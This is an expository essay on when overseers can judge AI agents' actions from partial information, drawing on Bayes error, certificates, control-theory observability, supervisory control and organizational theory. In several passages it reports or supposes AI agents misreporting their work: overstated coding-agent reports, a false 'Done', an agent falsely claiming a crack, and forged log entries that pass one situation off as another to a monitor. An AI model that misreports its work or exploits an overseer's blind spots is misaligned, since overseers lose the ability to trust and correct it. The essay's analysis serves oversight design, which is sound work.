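# When overseers can judge an AI's actions without seeing what the AI saw

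## What a verdict needs to depend on

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that acts on someone's behalf by reading files and messages, running other software, moving money or changing records. Organizations that use agents often assign an overseer, a person or another program, to give a verdict on whether an action or output is acceptable. The agent has usually seen far more than the overseer, since handing over every file, web page and message takes time and can expose private data. Some verdicts are still right despite this gap, but others are unreliable no matter how careful the overseer is.

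Suppose an agent grants refunds for an online shop after reading customers' messages, while its overseer sees only the amount and whether a receipt matches the purchase. One customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. Another requests a refund for the same model but admits to dropping it. The shop's policy covers only the kettle that arrived cracked. If the agent grants both refunds, the overseer sees a $40 refund with a matching receipt each time. A party's observation is what it sees of a situation, and situations are indistinguishable if they give the overseer exactly the same observation.

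Checks can also fail because the overseer puts in too little effort or lacks skill, and people tend to confuse these problems with information gaps, where the overseer lacks facts that the agent has. An overseer might have the whole message thread but only thirty seconds to read it, or have all afternoon but not know how the warranty treats a hairline crack. More time would help in the first case and training in the second, but neither would reveal who dropped the kettle, because that is an information gap. Information gaps are the subject here, and a shortage of effort or skill matters only where it affects the outcome of a case.

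Overseers can easily miss this distinction. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They could have produced it, so the problem was effort or skill rather than access to information. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks while their success at finding defects varied a great deal, which suggests that overseers' feeling of having checked properly is a poor guide to whether the check could have worked.

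### The basic condition

A situation includes the action and everything else that affects whether the action was acceptable. V is the correct verdict on a situation, and O is what the overseer sees of it. Because the overseer's rule can use only O, an error-free rule exists exactly when all situations with the same O have the same V.

If two situations look the same to the overseer but have different correct verdicts, any rule will return the same verdict for both and get one wrong. If no such pair exists, each observation has only one correct verdict, and a rule that returns that verdict is always right.

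The overseer can meet the condition without seeing most of what the agent saw. It needs only enough information to tell apart situations that call for different verdicts. If the agent read two hundred messages about delivery dates and the color of the kettle, the overseer doesn't need to see them unless the policy depends on those details.

The condition also depends on the specification, the statement of what the action was supposed to achieve. Suppose the shop refunded all purchases under $50 that had a matching receipt, whatever the reason, and no others. The overseer's two facts would then be enough to judge every case. So when an overseer sees too little to judge correctly, we can either show the overseer more or change the task so that the correct verdict depends on less.

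### Counting the errors that remain

Most real arrangements fail the condition somewhere, and then the useful number is how many errors the best possible rule still makes. For each observation the rule has to pick one verdict. It does best to pick the more probable one, and it errs whenever the less probable one was correct. Adding up over all observations o gives

minimum error = Σₒ min( P(o, acceptable), P(o, unacceptable) ).

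Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Suppose the shop audits 100 refunds that its agent wanted to grant, and someone reads all the messages. For simplicity, assume the amount carries no information.

| What the overseer sees | Refunds | Right | Wrong | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching receipt | 60 | 57 | 3 | Accept | 3 |
| No matching receipt | 40 | 10 | 30 | Reject | 10 |

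The best rule based on the overseer's two facts makes 13 errors, so a cleverer overseer with the same facts couldn't make fewer. The rule accepts three unacceptable refunds (false negatives) and rejects ten acceptable ones (false positives). Accepting every refund would result in 33 errors.

The overseer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets AI systems that check proofs the target of rejecting as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a small fixed share of the valid ones. With a 5% limit in the shop example, the overseer could not reject every refund without a receipt, because that would turn away 10 of the 67 good claims, or about 15%. It could reject roughly a third of the no-receipt refunds at random, but it would then stop only about 10 of the 33 bad claims.

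Learning a further fact can reduce the overseer's errors. Suppose the warehouse scans returned items, and the overseer learns whether a scan exists. Among the 40 refunds without a receipt, a scan exists for 9 of the 10 right ones and 2 of the 30 wrong ones. The overseer should accept the 11 with a scan (2 errors) and reject the other 29 (1 error), which reduces the errors in this group from 10 to 3. If all 60 refunds with a receipt also have a scan, the verdicts on them stay the same, and the total falls from 13 errors to 6. The three errors among those 60 are the dropped kettles, whose owners sent them back like everyone else. The information that distinguishes them from the rest is still in the messages.

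Not every relevant fact helps. Suppose the overseer learned instead which customers had bought from the shop before, and that this held for 8 of the 10 right refunds without a receipt and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. A no-receipt refund to a returning customer is right 40% of the time, against 10% for a new customer. That is real information, and it saves no errors at all, because rejection remains the better bet for both groups. A new fact lowers the count only if it changes the best verdict for somebody. (If the two kinds of error differ in cost, the threshold moves. Should wrongly rejecting a claim cost the shop twice as much as wrongly paying one, the overseer ought to start accepting the returning customers.)

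The formula's one weakness is that it takes the frequencies as given. If customers or the agent learn that a matching receipt is enough, bad claims with receipts will probably become more common, and the 3 in 60 will grow. The exact condition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how often anything happens.

### Tests that an evaluator can grade

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a general theory of AI evaluation on the same basis. Every agent, including an evaluator, sorts its possible inputs into cells and can't tell apart two inputs in the same cell. Anything it computes from what it perceives, including a verdict, is therefore the same for every input in a cell. This is the first half of the proof above.

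Mahran then defines a test as a set of cases, each with a set of acceptable replies. A test is gradable by an evaluator when any two cases that the evaluator can't tell apart have the same acceptable replies. In the refund task, the cases are the customers' claims and the replies are "grant" and "refuse". The overseer can't grade this task in Mahran's sense, because the two kettles look alike to it but call for opposite replies. An evaluator can still give grades on such a test. But if it perceives each case and each reply separately, it is in effect applying a different rule, which has the same acceptable replies for both cases, so it will wrongly accept or reject some reply to at least one of them. It gets no warning of this error, and Mahran points out that its passes look no different from those of an evaluator that can tell the cases apart.

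In the paper's example, a worked solution has reasoning that is either valid or flawed and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. A judge whose rubric covers only the final answer sorts them into ten cells, each holding one valid and one flawed solution. No rubric limited to the final answer can separate the two, however long it is. A second observer that sees only the reasoning sorts the solutions into just two cells, but together with the judge it separates all twenty. A second copy of the judge would add nothing. In general, a new monitor helps exactly when it separates some pair that the existing monitors together do not.

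The theory leaves out a good deal. It treats perception as exact, but real receipt-matching software sometimes misreads a digit. It also treats randomness as part of the input and excludes agents that carry memory from one case to the next. A test is guaranteed to expose a weak examinee only if someone tries the confusing pair of cases, and Mahran doesn't work out how many tries that takes. Gradability is also yes-or-no, so knowing that the refund task isn't gradable doesn't tell us the error rate. The error formula is needed to show that it is 13 in 100.

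The most important omission is competence. Mahran lets an agent compute any function of what it perceives, and the basic condition does the same by requiring only that a rule exist. A given overseer might still be unable to find that rule or run it in reasonable time.

### Reports and certificates

An agent can close an information gap by telling the overseer what it knows, for example by adding "customer says the kettle arrived cracked" to a refund only when that is true. But if the agent can add that line whether or not it is true, and its training rewarded approval, the overseer sees "$40, receipt matches, agent reports a crack" for both kettles, and the condition still fails.

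Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, finds a related problem even when the AI and the human share a goal. In this mathematical game, the AI privately knows the quality of the action it proposes, and the human privately knows what she wants. In some cases, the AI knows that its action is harmful and that a shutdown would help, but the human relies on her prior expectation and doesn't step in. Tong attributes this avoidable harm to the fact that messages about the need for oversight aren't credible.

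When an agent controls the report, what it can hide depends on the overseer's other sources. Mahran assumes that the overseer checks its sources against one another and that the agent can't interfere with the ones outside its control. He proves that the agent can then pass off one situation as another exactly when every source outside its control gives the same reading for both and the source it controls would have given different ones. The refund agent can therefore pass off a dropped kettle as one that arrived cracked, but it can't pass off a purchase without a receipt as one with a receipt. Asking the agent for a longer explanation doesn't change what it can hide, but adding a log that it can't write to may.

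In practice, an overseer who relies on an agent's own report can be misled. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false claims in the reports that coding agents write about their own work, and 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated how far the task had succeeded. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was meant to update tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy. An overseer could have caught this by opening the pull request, but not from the report and the test results alone. Agents can also overclaim without any instruction or incentive to conceal anything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies such cases and detects them by comparing the agents' claims with the records of the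 tools they used. It also cites a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes.

So a report helps to the extent that the overseer can catch a false one. In the limiting case, the agent supplies a certificate with its action. A certificate is evidence that the overseer can check alone and that cannot be produced for an unacceptable action. For example, an agent that claims 8,633 is not prime can attach the factors 89 and 97. The overseer multiplies them and doesn't have to judge whether the agent is honest, because no such pair exists for a prime. A mathematical proof that a program checks line by line works the same way.

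In the refund case, arithmetic can't provide the impossibility, but a damage record digitally signed by the delivery company would, provided that the agent can't forge the signature and the company records damage truthfully. The record would show that the kettle broke in transit, but not whether the customer has already had a refund. Some valid claims will have no such record because the driver didn't look in the box, so an overseer that requires one will reject some acceptable refunds.

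### Whether checking is easier than producing

Certificates appeal partly because checking them can take very little effort. A task has verification asymmetry when checking an answer takes much less effort than finding it. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as a standard case, since a puzzle is hard to solve but its solution is trivial to check. Wei notes that not every task is like this. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

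Wei adds that people can improve the asymmetry by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or good test cases for a programming problem. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded score.

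Computer science has a related, precise idea in the class NP, which contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The P versus NP question, as Lance Fortnow informally puts it in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), is whether computers can efficiently compute everything they can efficiently verify. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anybody with a checker can also produce solutions by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between checking and solving is the computation the search requires. For 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, the search has turned out to require less computation than many assumed. Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found an algorithm for it that runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Checking a proposed solution takes a single pass through the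 formula, so the known methods for solving 3-SAT are still far slower than checking.

Checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if checking is easier than finding within NP, that tells us little about problems in general. For other problems, checking can be harder. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

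A person who delegates work doesn't need a method for telling whether any given program halts. She can ask for a program that plainly halts, and send back anything she can't follow. This works less well when she wants the absence of something, such as security holes. Once someone points to a hole in a piece of software, others can usually confirm it, but confirming that none remain means covering every input an attacker might try.

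John Wentworth extends this doubt to ordinary goods in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Wentworth says that Paul Christiano, a fellow AI alignment researcher, believes checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any household object, such as a chair, keyboard or refrigerator, would reveal faults that make life worse and that the buyer never noticed. Buyers get the properties they can easily check, which don't include everything they care about.

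A commenter on the essay objects that this attacks a different claim. "Checking is easier than producing" is a comparison, so hidden faults in a refrigerator count against it only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults. Wentworth answers that a single property can block delegation to AI if it is necessary for safety and hard to check. The comparison seems to help only the buyer of chairs, who can always rely on a shop's reputation instead. An overseer who has to give a verdict needs the check to be feasible, however hard producing would be, so Wentworth has the stronger argument there.

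Studies of AI systems disagree on whether models are better at checking than at producing, partly because the studies measure different things. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then judged their own steps, with human annotators as the standard. Each model's share of correct judgments was higher than its share of correct steps. A model could match its share of correct steps by approving every step, so the result shows only that the models caught some of their own errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work that found no gap between producing and checking for one model on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models did better at producing than at checking.

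Checking code used to be easier than writing it, but this may be reversing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that coding agents can now easily generate plausible solutions, and that the harder problem is establishing that these solutions do what the user intended. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) similarly notes that a 200-line script can take more effort to review than to write, because the reader has to reconstruct the author's logic.

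This dispute is about effort, but a check that takes little effort may still need information that the overseer doesn't have. BrowseComp, one of Wei's own examples, is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Finding an answer may take hundreds of pages, while checking one is quick because the checker can search for it directly. A checker without web access couldn't do this, even though the task would be just as asymmetric. Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. Visitors can see that the photos load, but two sites can look identical to them while one stores its passwords unprotected.

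An overseer can also have every relevant fact but lack the computing power to reach a verdict. Suppose the overseer is given a 600-digit number, made by multiplying two large secret primes, and asked whether it is the product of exactly two primes. The number alone determines the answer, but working it out may take more computing power than anyone has. Supplying the two primes as a certificate makes the check quick without adding any information that the number didn't already determine. The delivery company's damage record, by contrast, supplies a missing fact. It takes a few seconds to read, but no amount of computing on "$40, receipt matches" would have produced its contents.

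## A vehicle tracked by its position alone: observability in control theory

The shop's overseer sees each refund once. A series of readings of something that changes over time can reveal a fact that no single reading contains. Control engineers have a mature theory of when this works, because they often have to steer machines whose inner workings they can't measure directly.

Engineers describe a system by its state, a list of numbers that, together with any later inputs, determines what the system will do next. Sensor readings, called outputs, usually depend on only part of the state. A system is observable, in the sense Rudolf Kalman introduced, if someone who knows how it works can calculate the whole state from its inputs and outputs over a finite time.

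The state of a refrigerated truck in this example is its position, its speed and the temperature of its cargo. The speed and temperature stay constant, and the overseer sees only the position, once every two minutes. If the position is 10 km at one reading and 13 km at the next, the truck covered 3 km in two minutes, or 90 km/h, so the overseer can enforce a limit of 80 km/h without a speedometer. But no number of readings will show whether the cargo is cold, because trucks with the same starting position and speed pass through the same positions whether they carry fish at 2°C or at 20°C.

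### The rank test

Each reading is a weighted sum of the three numbers in the starting state. The second reading, for example, is the starting position plus the speed. Engineers call the table of weights the observability matrix.

| Reading | Weight on position | Weight on speed | Weight on temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the matrix A turns one step's state into the next and C picks out what the sensors measure, the rows are C, CA and CA². The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after discarding, one at a time, any row that is a sum of multiples of the other remaining rows. Here the third row is twice the second minus the first, so the rank is 2. Kalman's observability requires a rank of 3, the number of state variables. Further readings can't raise the rank, because in a system with n state variables every row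 after the nth is a sum of multiples of the first n.

An overseer rarely needs the whole state. Functional observability concerns only a chosen function of it, such as the speed. A system has this property, as Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024) define it in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, if the inputs and outputs over some finite time determine the function's value, whatever the starting state. To test for it, write the function as a row of weights F and add that row to the observability matrix M. The function is recoverable exactly when

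rank(M with F added) = rank(M).

Speed has the row (0, 1, 0), which is the second row of the table minus the first, so the rank stays at 2. The same subtraction applied to the readings, 13 − 10, gives the speed itself. Temperature has the row (0, 0, 1), which raises the rank to 3. Whenever a function fails the test, some change to the state alters the function and leaves every reading as it was. This is the basic condition for a correct verdict, with the function's value in place of the verdict. (An ambiguity theorem about training AI on human ratings has the same form.)

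Plausible shortcuts to the test can give wrong answers. Earlier researchers proposed one based on the system's eigenvalues, but Montanari, Duan and Motter give a three-variable system where it fails. We can read their example as a vehicle with constant acceleration whose only sensor is an accelerometer. The shortcut implies that speed can be determined from the accelerometer's readings, although these are the same at 20 km/h as at 100. The rank test above correctly shows that speed can't be determined from them.

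An observer can recover a hidden fact if it affects something visible. Suppose the truck's cooling unit draws power from the engine, so that at every step each degree of cargo temperature lowers the speed by 0.01 km per step. The third row becomes (1, 2, −0.01), the rank rises to 3, and readings of 10, 13 and 15.96 km imply a temperature of 4°C. But an error of just 50 meters in the third reading would shift this estimate by 5 degrees. The rank test doesn't measure this sensitivity, because any nonzero effect, however small, gives the same rank.

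### A driver whose actions the overseer can't see

So far the driver has not accelerated or braked. If the driver does and the overseer has a record of it, the overseer can subtract the known effects and proceed as before. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) works out what happens without such a record. Each action by the driver becomes another unknown with its own column in the matrix, and a function of the state is recoverable if adding its row still leaves the rank unchanged. With no unknown inputs, this test reduces to the functional test and, for the whole state, to Kalman's.

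The overseer can still work out the truck's speed, but only after the fact. The driver's first change of speed doesn't show up until the third reading, so 13 − 10 still gives the speed over the first step. The overseer would need a pedal record to calculate how fast the truck is going now, because the truck may already have sped up, which won't show until the next reading. This delay is acceptable for issuing fines, but not for stepping in before the truck reaches a bend.

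The temperature again cannot be determined, even in the version where warm cargo slows the truck. A slight loss of speed could now come from the cargo or from the driver's use of the pedals, and each further reading adds another unknown action.

Darouach also shows that a fact can be recoverable in principle but impossible to estimate reliably. In one example, similar to the truck with an unknown driver, a sensor gives a continuous reading y. The hidden quantity equals y plus y's rate of change, so anyone with a perfect record of y could calculate it. But y can shrink toward zero while oscillating faster and faster, as sin(t²)/(t+1) does, and the hidden quantity then keeps swinging between about −2 and 2. Readings with any error would eventually fail to show those swings. Darouach proves that such systems have no stable observer, which is a standard kind of estimator whose error shrinks to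 zero over time.

The wiggles in this example require ever stronger inputs, so the problem is less severe if the overseer knows a limit on how strong the driver's inputs can be. A truck can't change speed arbitrarily fast, so if its position barely changes for a minute, it can't have been moving at high speed during that minute.

### Placing sensors in large networks

The same theory helps engineers decide what to measure. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) represents a system as a network, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects how the second changes. In the usual case, where each variable of interest also affects its own future, a set of sensors is enough to estimate those variables, for almost all strengths of the connections, if a chain of arrows leads from each of them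 to some sensor. In the original truck, an arrow leads from speed to position, but none leads from temperature to any other variable.

Finding the smallest set of sensors is computationally hard, so the paper uses a fast approximate method, which it applies to metabolic networks, the maps of chemical reactions in cells. Recovering the complete state would require monitoring 8–16% of all metabolites, the chemicals involved. If only a random 1% of metabolites mattered, monitoring 0.17–0.24% of all metabolites would be enough. An overseer who can say in advance which facts matter may therefore need dozens of times fewer sensors than one who wants to know everything.

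These figures depend only on which variables affect which, so they don't establish how accurate the estimates would be. A long chain of weak effects counts as much as a short strong one. The same team tested accuracy in a simulated epidemic that spread by air travel. Their estimator used death figures from 4 cities to predict when infections would peak in 15 target cities, and it did much better than running the model forward from uncertain starting figures. The complete state was unobservable in that simulation. The team describes it as an open problem how well such estimators perform when the model and the measurements have bounded errors.

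### Supervisors that allow or forbid events

Many overseers have to allow or forbid particular actions rather than estimate a quantity. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, survey a branch of control theory that they founded for this kind of problem. The theory describes a system by the events that can occur in it, such as "packet received" or "machine breakdown". A history is the sequence of events so far. A supervisor can see some types of event and forbid some types, not necessarily the same ones.

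Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, asked when a supervisor can enforce a given specification from the events it sees. Their condition is that histories which look alike must call for the same decision. Komenda and Masopust (2019), in *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, give a compact version. Let L be the set of histories that can physically occur, K the set that the specification permits, and P(s) what the supervisor sees of a history s. For any two histories s and s′ and any event e that the supervisor can forbid:

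if P(s) = P(s′), s′ ∈ K, se ∈ K and s′e ∈ L, then s′e ∈ K.

Suppose two histories look alike and the specification has permitted both so far. If it permits an event after one of them, it must also permit that event after the other, provided the event could occur there. The specification must also be controllable, meaning that events the supervisor can't forbid, such as breakdowns, never violate it. The main result, restated in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013), is that a supervisor can enforce exactly the specification, without getting the system stuck, if and only if the specification meets both conditions.

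Suppose an AI agent may delete a file only after someone has backed it up, and a supervisor that sees only the system's log decides whether to allow the deletion.

| History so far | Correct decision | Log if the system doesn't record backups | Log if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Forbid | Empty | Empty |
| Backup | Allow | Empty | "Backup" |

When the system doesn't record backups, the log is empty whether or not a file has been backed up, though the supervisor should allow the deletion only if it has. The supervisor can forbid every deletion, which is safe but blocks the legitimate ones, or allow every deletion and lose files. When the system does record backups, the supervisor can wait for the entry before allowing a deletion, without needing to see the file's contents or the agent's reasons for deleting it.

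However, the log has to match the specification closely. Suppose the backup must include the latest edits, but the system records backups and not edits. The histories "backup" and "backup, edit" then both appear as "backup". Deletion is allowed after the first but not the second, so the condition fails again.

For small systems, a computer can check Lin and Wonham's condition directly. Schmidt's lecture handout gives a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of states in the models. However, Ramadge and Wonham warn that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, so the check may be impractical for a large system.

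### Choosing a weaker rule when the condition fails

If the supervisor can't enforce a specification, a designer might look for the most permissive part of it that the supervisor can enforce, but there may be no single best answer. Suppose deletion is fine unless a lawyer has placed the file on hold, and the log doesn't record holds. The supervisor could block all holds and allow deletion, or allow holds and forbid deletion. Either arrangement meets Lin and Wonham's condition, but allowing both holds and deletion doesn't, because the supervisor couldn't tell whether a hold was in place.

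Normality is a stricter condition that avoids this problem. It requires that if a permitted history looks the same to the supervisor as another possible history, the specification permits that one too. Combining normal specifications always gives another normal one, so a most permissive choice exists. In the example, that choice allows holds and forbids deletion. However, Cai and colleagues explain that the supervisor can then forbid only events that it sees. This can be needlessly strict, because an administrator can permanently disable a command without being able to see who would have used it.

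Cai and colleagues therefore propose relative observability, which is weaker than normality but stronger than Lin and Wonham's condition. The designer fixes a reference set of histories at the start and compares all the histories in it that look the same to the supervisor, even those that a narrower specification would rule out. If the reference set in the hold example includes both holds and deletions, blocking holds no longer makes deletion acceptable. A most permissive choice again exists, and the supervisor may still forbid some events it can't observe.

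### Supervising from a simplified model

Designers of large systems often work out a supervisor's rules on a simplified model and then apply them to the real system. The simplified model can leave out the log entry that distinguishes two histories. Suppose the system doesn't record backups but writes a routine warning whenever a deletion is about to go ahead without one. The supervisor can then enforce the backup rule using the full log. If the simplified model keeps only backups and deletions, it omits the warning, and the rule looks unenforceable.

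Observation consistency excludes such mismatches. Whenever two histories in the simplified model look alike, some detailed versions of them must also look alike to the supervisor of the full system. Komenda and Masopust reported in 2019 that an algorithm could always check this condition, but they listed the question as open in *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022). Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2026) that no such algorithm exists, even for systems with only five types of event.

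Miao and colleagues also show that observation consistency can be checked if every loop in the system contains an event that the supervisor sees and the simplified model keeps. This condition prevents the two descriptions from diverging indefinitely. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm needs only a moderate amount of memory, but no known method is fast in all cases. Designers can avoid the check by keeping every logged event in the simplified model or by logging every event that the model keeps, since either choice guarantees observation consistency. An overseer who receives summaries of an agent's log could ask for either guarantee, but a summary that keeps every entry would save little reading.

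### Known models and honest sensors

All these theorems assume that the overseer knows how the system works. The calculation 13 − 10 gives the truck's speed only if the truck moved under its own power. If it was on a ferry, the position readings might be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. Engineers can often write down a truck's equations or list the events in a factory. For an AI agent that can run arbitrary software, nobody has a complete list of possible histories, so an overseer can't rule out two histories that look the same in the log but call for different decisions. The theorems are still useful for finding failures, because one realistic pair of this kind proves that the log is inadequate.

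The theorems also assume that sensors report what they measure. Redundant sensors can relax this assumption. Montanari and colleagues simulated an attack on a power grid that replaced one sensor's data with a copy of a neighboring sensor's. They built many estimators, each using half of the sensors, and compared the estimates with the suspect sensor's data. The mismatch was clear after about a quarter of a second. But they knew the grid's equations, and the attacker controlled only one sensor.

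An attacker who can influence both the system and its only sensor is much harder to catch. In one of Darouach's examples, a quantity that would die away on its own grows without limit while the sensor keeps reading zero, because the same unknown input drives the quantity up and cancels it in the reading. The backup log has a similar weakness if the agent can write to it, since a false "backup" entry would work like the refund agent's false report of a crack.

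## Delegated work in organizations: watching the work, measuring the result, or neither

Managers routinely judge people who know far more about a job than they do, and they can't model an employee with equations as an engineer tracking a truck can model the truck. But managers can use incentives, which the engineer can't, because employees care what happens to them. An employer who can't always tell good work from bad may still be able to set pay, inspections and promotions so that bad work isn't worth doing. Whether this succeeds depends on what the manager can see and how employees react once they know what that is.

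### Ouchi's two questions

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) sorts jobs by whether the organization can measure the results of the work and whether it understands the process well enough to know which steps lead to a good result.

| Ouchi's example | Can it measure results? | Does it understand the process? | Form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
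| Tin-can plant | Poorly | Yes | Watch the work |
| High-fashion boutique | Yes | No | Measure the result |
| Apollo moon program | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Research laboratory | Poorly | No | Neither; rely on selection and shared values |

If every worker and machine in the can plant follows the right steps, good cans come out, and nobody has to inspect them. In terms of the basic condition, the steps alone determine the correct verdict. Nobody can list the steps that make someone a good buyer of dresses, but the boutique can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns on leftover stock. The Apollo program could have judged its work accurately by whether the capsule came back, but that result would have come too late to prevent a failure. Because even one failure would have been too serious, the program had hundreds of ground controllers monitor every step.

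Ouchi developed these ideas while working with the parts distribution division of a large company. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. To buy a part, a purchasing officer sent a description to three or four manufacturers, compared their quotes, considered what he knew about their reliability and placed an order. He didn't have to find out whether a factory was efficient, because a wasteful one would usually quote a higher price. His manager could judge most of his decisions by whether he had kept costs down.

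No one submits competing bids to pick the right part off a shelf, so the warehouse foreman watched the pickers and packers, asked why they did things a particular way, and checked each worker's output record at the end of the day. Ouchi imagines a warehouse manager who tries to use prices instead. She would have to set a price for every task and determine when it was done. That would require performance standards and supervisors to apply them, so she would rebuild the hierarchy she wanted to replace.

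Ouchi attributes the difference in staff numbers to prices, but the comparison is weak evidence for this because much of a warehouse's work is moving goods, which no system of bids would do. The proportion of managers seems a better guide to how much supervision each department needed, and it was slightly higher in purchasing (3 of 22) than in the warehouses (about 150 of 1,400). The bids clearly reduced the need for investigation, since each officer could handle roughly 5,000 items a year. When only one or two manufacturers could make a part, bids no longer had this effect, and the company had to examine the contract and the officer's conduct more closely.

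The foreman both watched the work and measured its results. In an earlier study of employees at five levels of a hierarchy, Ouchi and Mary Ann Maguire found that managers' use of one kind of control was independent of their use of the other, so the two are not substitutes. Managers watched behavior when they understood how the work led to results and could therefore give instructions. They measured output when they needed to show others legitimate evidence of performance. That makes sense, because a sales figure is easier to pass to a director who has never visited the shop than a foreman's impressions are. But the study describes what managers do, so it doesn't establish that using both kinds of control leads to better verdicts.

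In a research laboratory, neither watching the work nor measuring the result works well. Nobody can write rules that lead to a discovery, and others may take fifty years to appreciate one. Ouchi argues that such organizations rely on what he calls clan control. They select people who have spent years absorbing a profession's values, and they reinforce those values through ceremonies such as seminars and society meetings. On this view, an organization can tolerate vague evaluation only if its members' goals barely differ from its own.

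One of Ouchi's examples suggests that a clan may also have better information. Chinese-American and Japanese-American lending societies made business loans that banks would have refused as far too risky. Members had to be born into the community, so they shared its values and also knew a great deal about the applicants. A bank that hired equally principled loan officers would still have lacked that knowledge.

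### Government agencies whose work or results are out of sight

The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) similarly classified government agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results.

| Type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see its outcomes? | Example from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Social Security Administration |
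| Procedural | Yes | No | Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| Craft | No | Yes | Wage and Hour Division of the Labor Department |
| Coping | No | No | A city police department |

Managers at the Social Security Administration can count the claims their staff process and check whether retired people receive the right amounts. Managers at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can check whether an inspector followed the rules, but can't easily tell whether the inspection prevented an illness that would have taken twenty years to appear. Wage investigators work away from their managers, who can still find out whether an employer has started to pay the wages it owes. When a police officer calms a quarrel, usually no supervisor is there, and nobody knows what would have happened without the officer.

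Ouchi asks whether an organization understands the work, while Wilson asks whether managers can see it. The boutique's owner could watch her buyer all day and still not know which dresses will sell. A wage investigator's manager may know what a good investigation involves but not be there to watch the investigator work. A video recording would help the manager much more than the owner, because only the manager is missing information about what the worker did.

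Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, doubts that better city-wide statistics would help in judging the police. Murders can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to policing. Response times and arrest rates describe what officers do, and may have no relation to public order. Wilson proposes that departments aim for safer and more orderly neighborhoods, which people can check on the spot. A department could pay a resident to count panhandlers and suspected drug dealers on a street at set times, or survey residents before and after it tries a new tactic.

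This changes the specification so that the overseer can get the facts needed for a correct verdict. But the new goal differs slightly from the old one, and Wilson accepts that the city's crime rate could get worse while conditions in its neighborhoods improve. Some offenders will also move a few streets away, where crime isn't being measured, although Wilson cites evidence that a large share of the crime usually does not move.

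Reformers have often made the opposite mistake of assuming that every agency's results are visible. *Building Resilience in Public Organizations* (Van de Walle, 2014) describes Wilson's complaint that reformers treat all agencies as production agencies and impose tight procedures and detailed record-keeping on them. But very few government organizations have activities and outcomes that are easy to define.

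### When an extra signal is worth using

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) analyzes an employer who can't see a worker's effort, only a result that depends on both effort and luck. Paying more for good results gives the worker a reason to try, but it also exposes him to bad luck. A worker who dislikes risk will want higher average pay in return. Basing pay partly on a further signal is valuable if it lets the employer keep the incentive while reducing the risk.

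Let a be the worker's effort, x the result and y the extra signal, and let f(x, y | a) be the probability of seeing x and y together given that effort. Holmström's result is that y is worthless exactly when

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x | a).

Effort then appears only in the factor that contains the result, x, so once the employer knows x, the signal, y, provides no further evidence about effort. In every other case, some contract that uses y makes the employer or the worker better off and neither worse off.

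Suppose a courier can work hard or slack off, and slacking off is worth $6 a day to him. Half of all days are stormy. The employer sees only whether he delivers late.

| | Chance of being late if he works hard | Chance if he slacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Clear days | 5% | 45% | 9 |
| Stormy days | 55% | 75% | 1.4 |

If the employer ignores the weather, she needs a $20 fine for lateness. Slacking raises the courier's chance of being late by 30 percentage points, so it adds $6 to his expected fines, which cancels what he gains from slacking. But a courier who works hard still pays the fine on 30% of days. If she fines him only for being late on clear days, a hard worker pays on just 2.5% of all days and a slacker on 22.5%. A $30 fine is then enough, because the difference is 20 percentage points and 20% of $30 is again $6.

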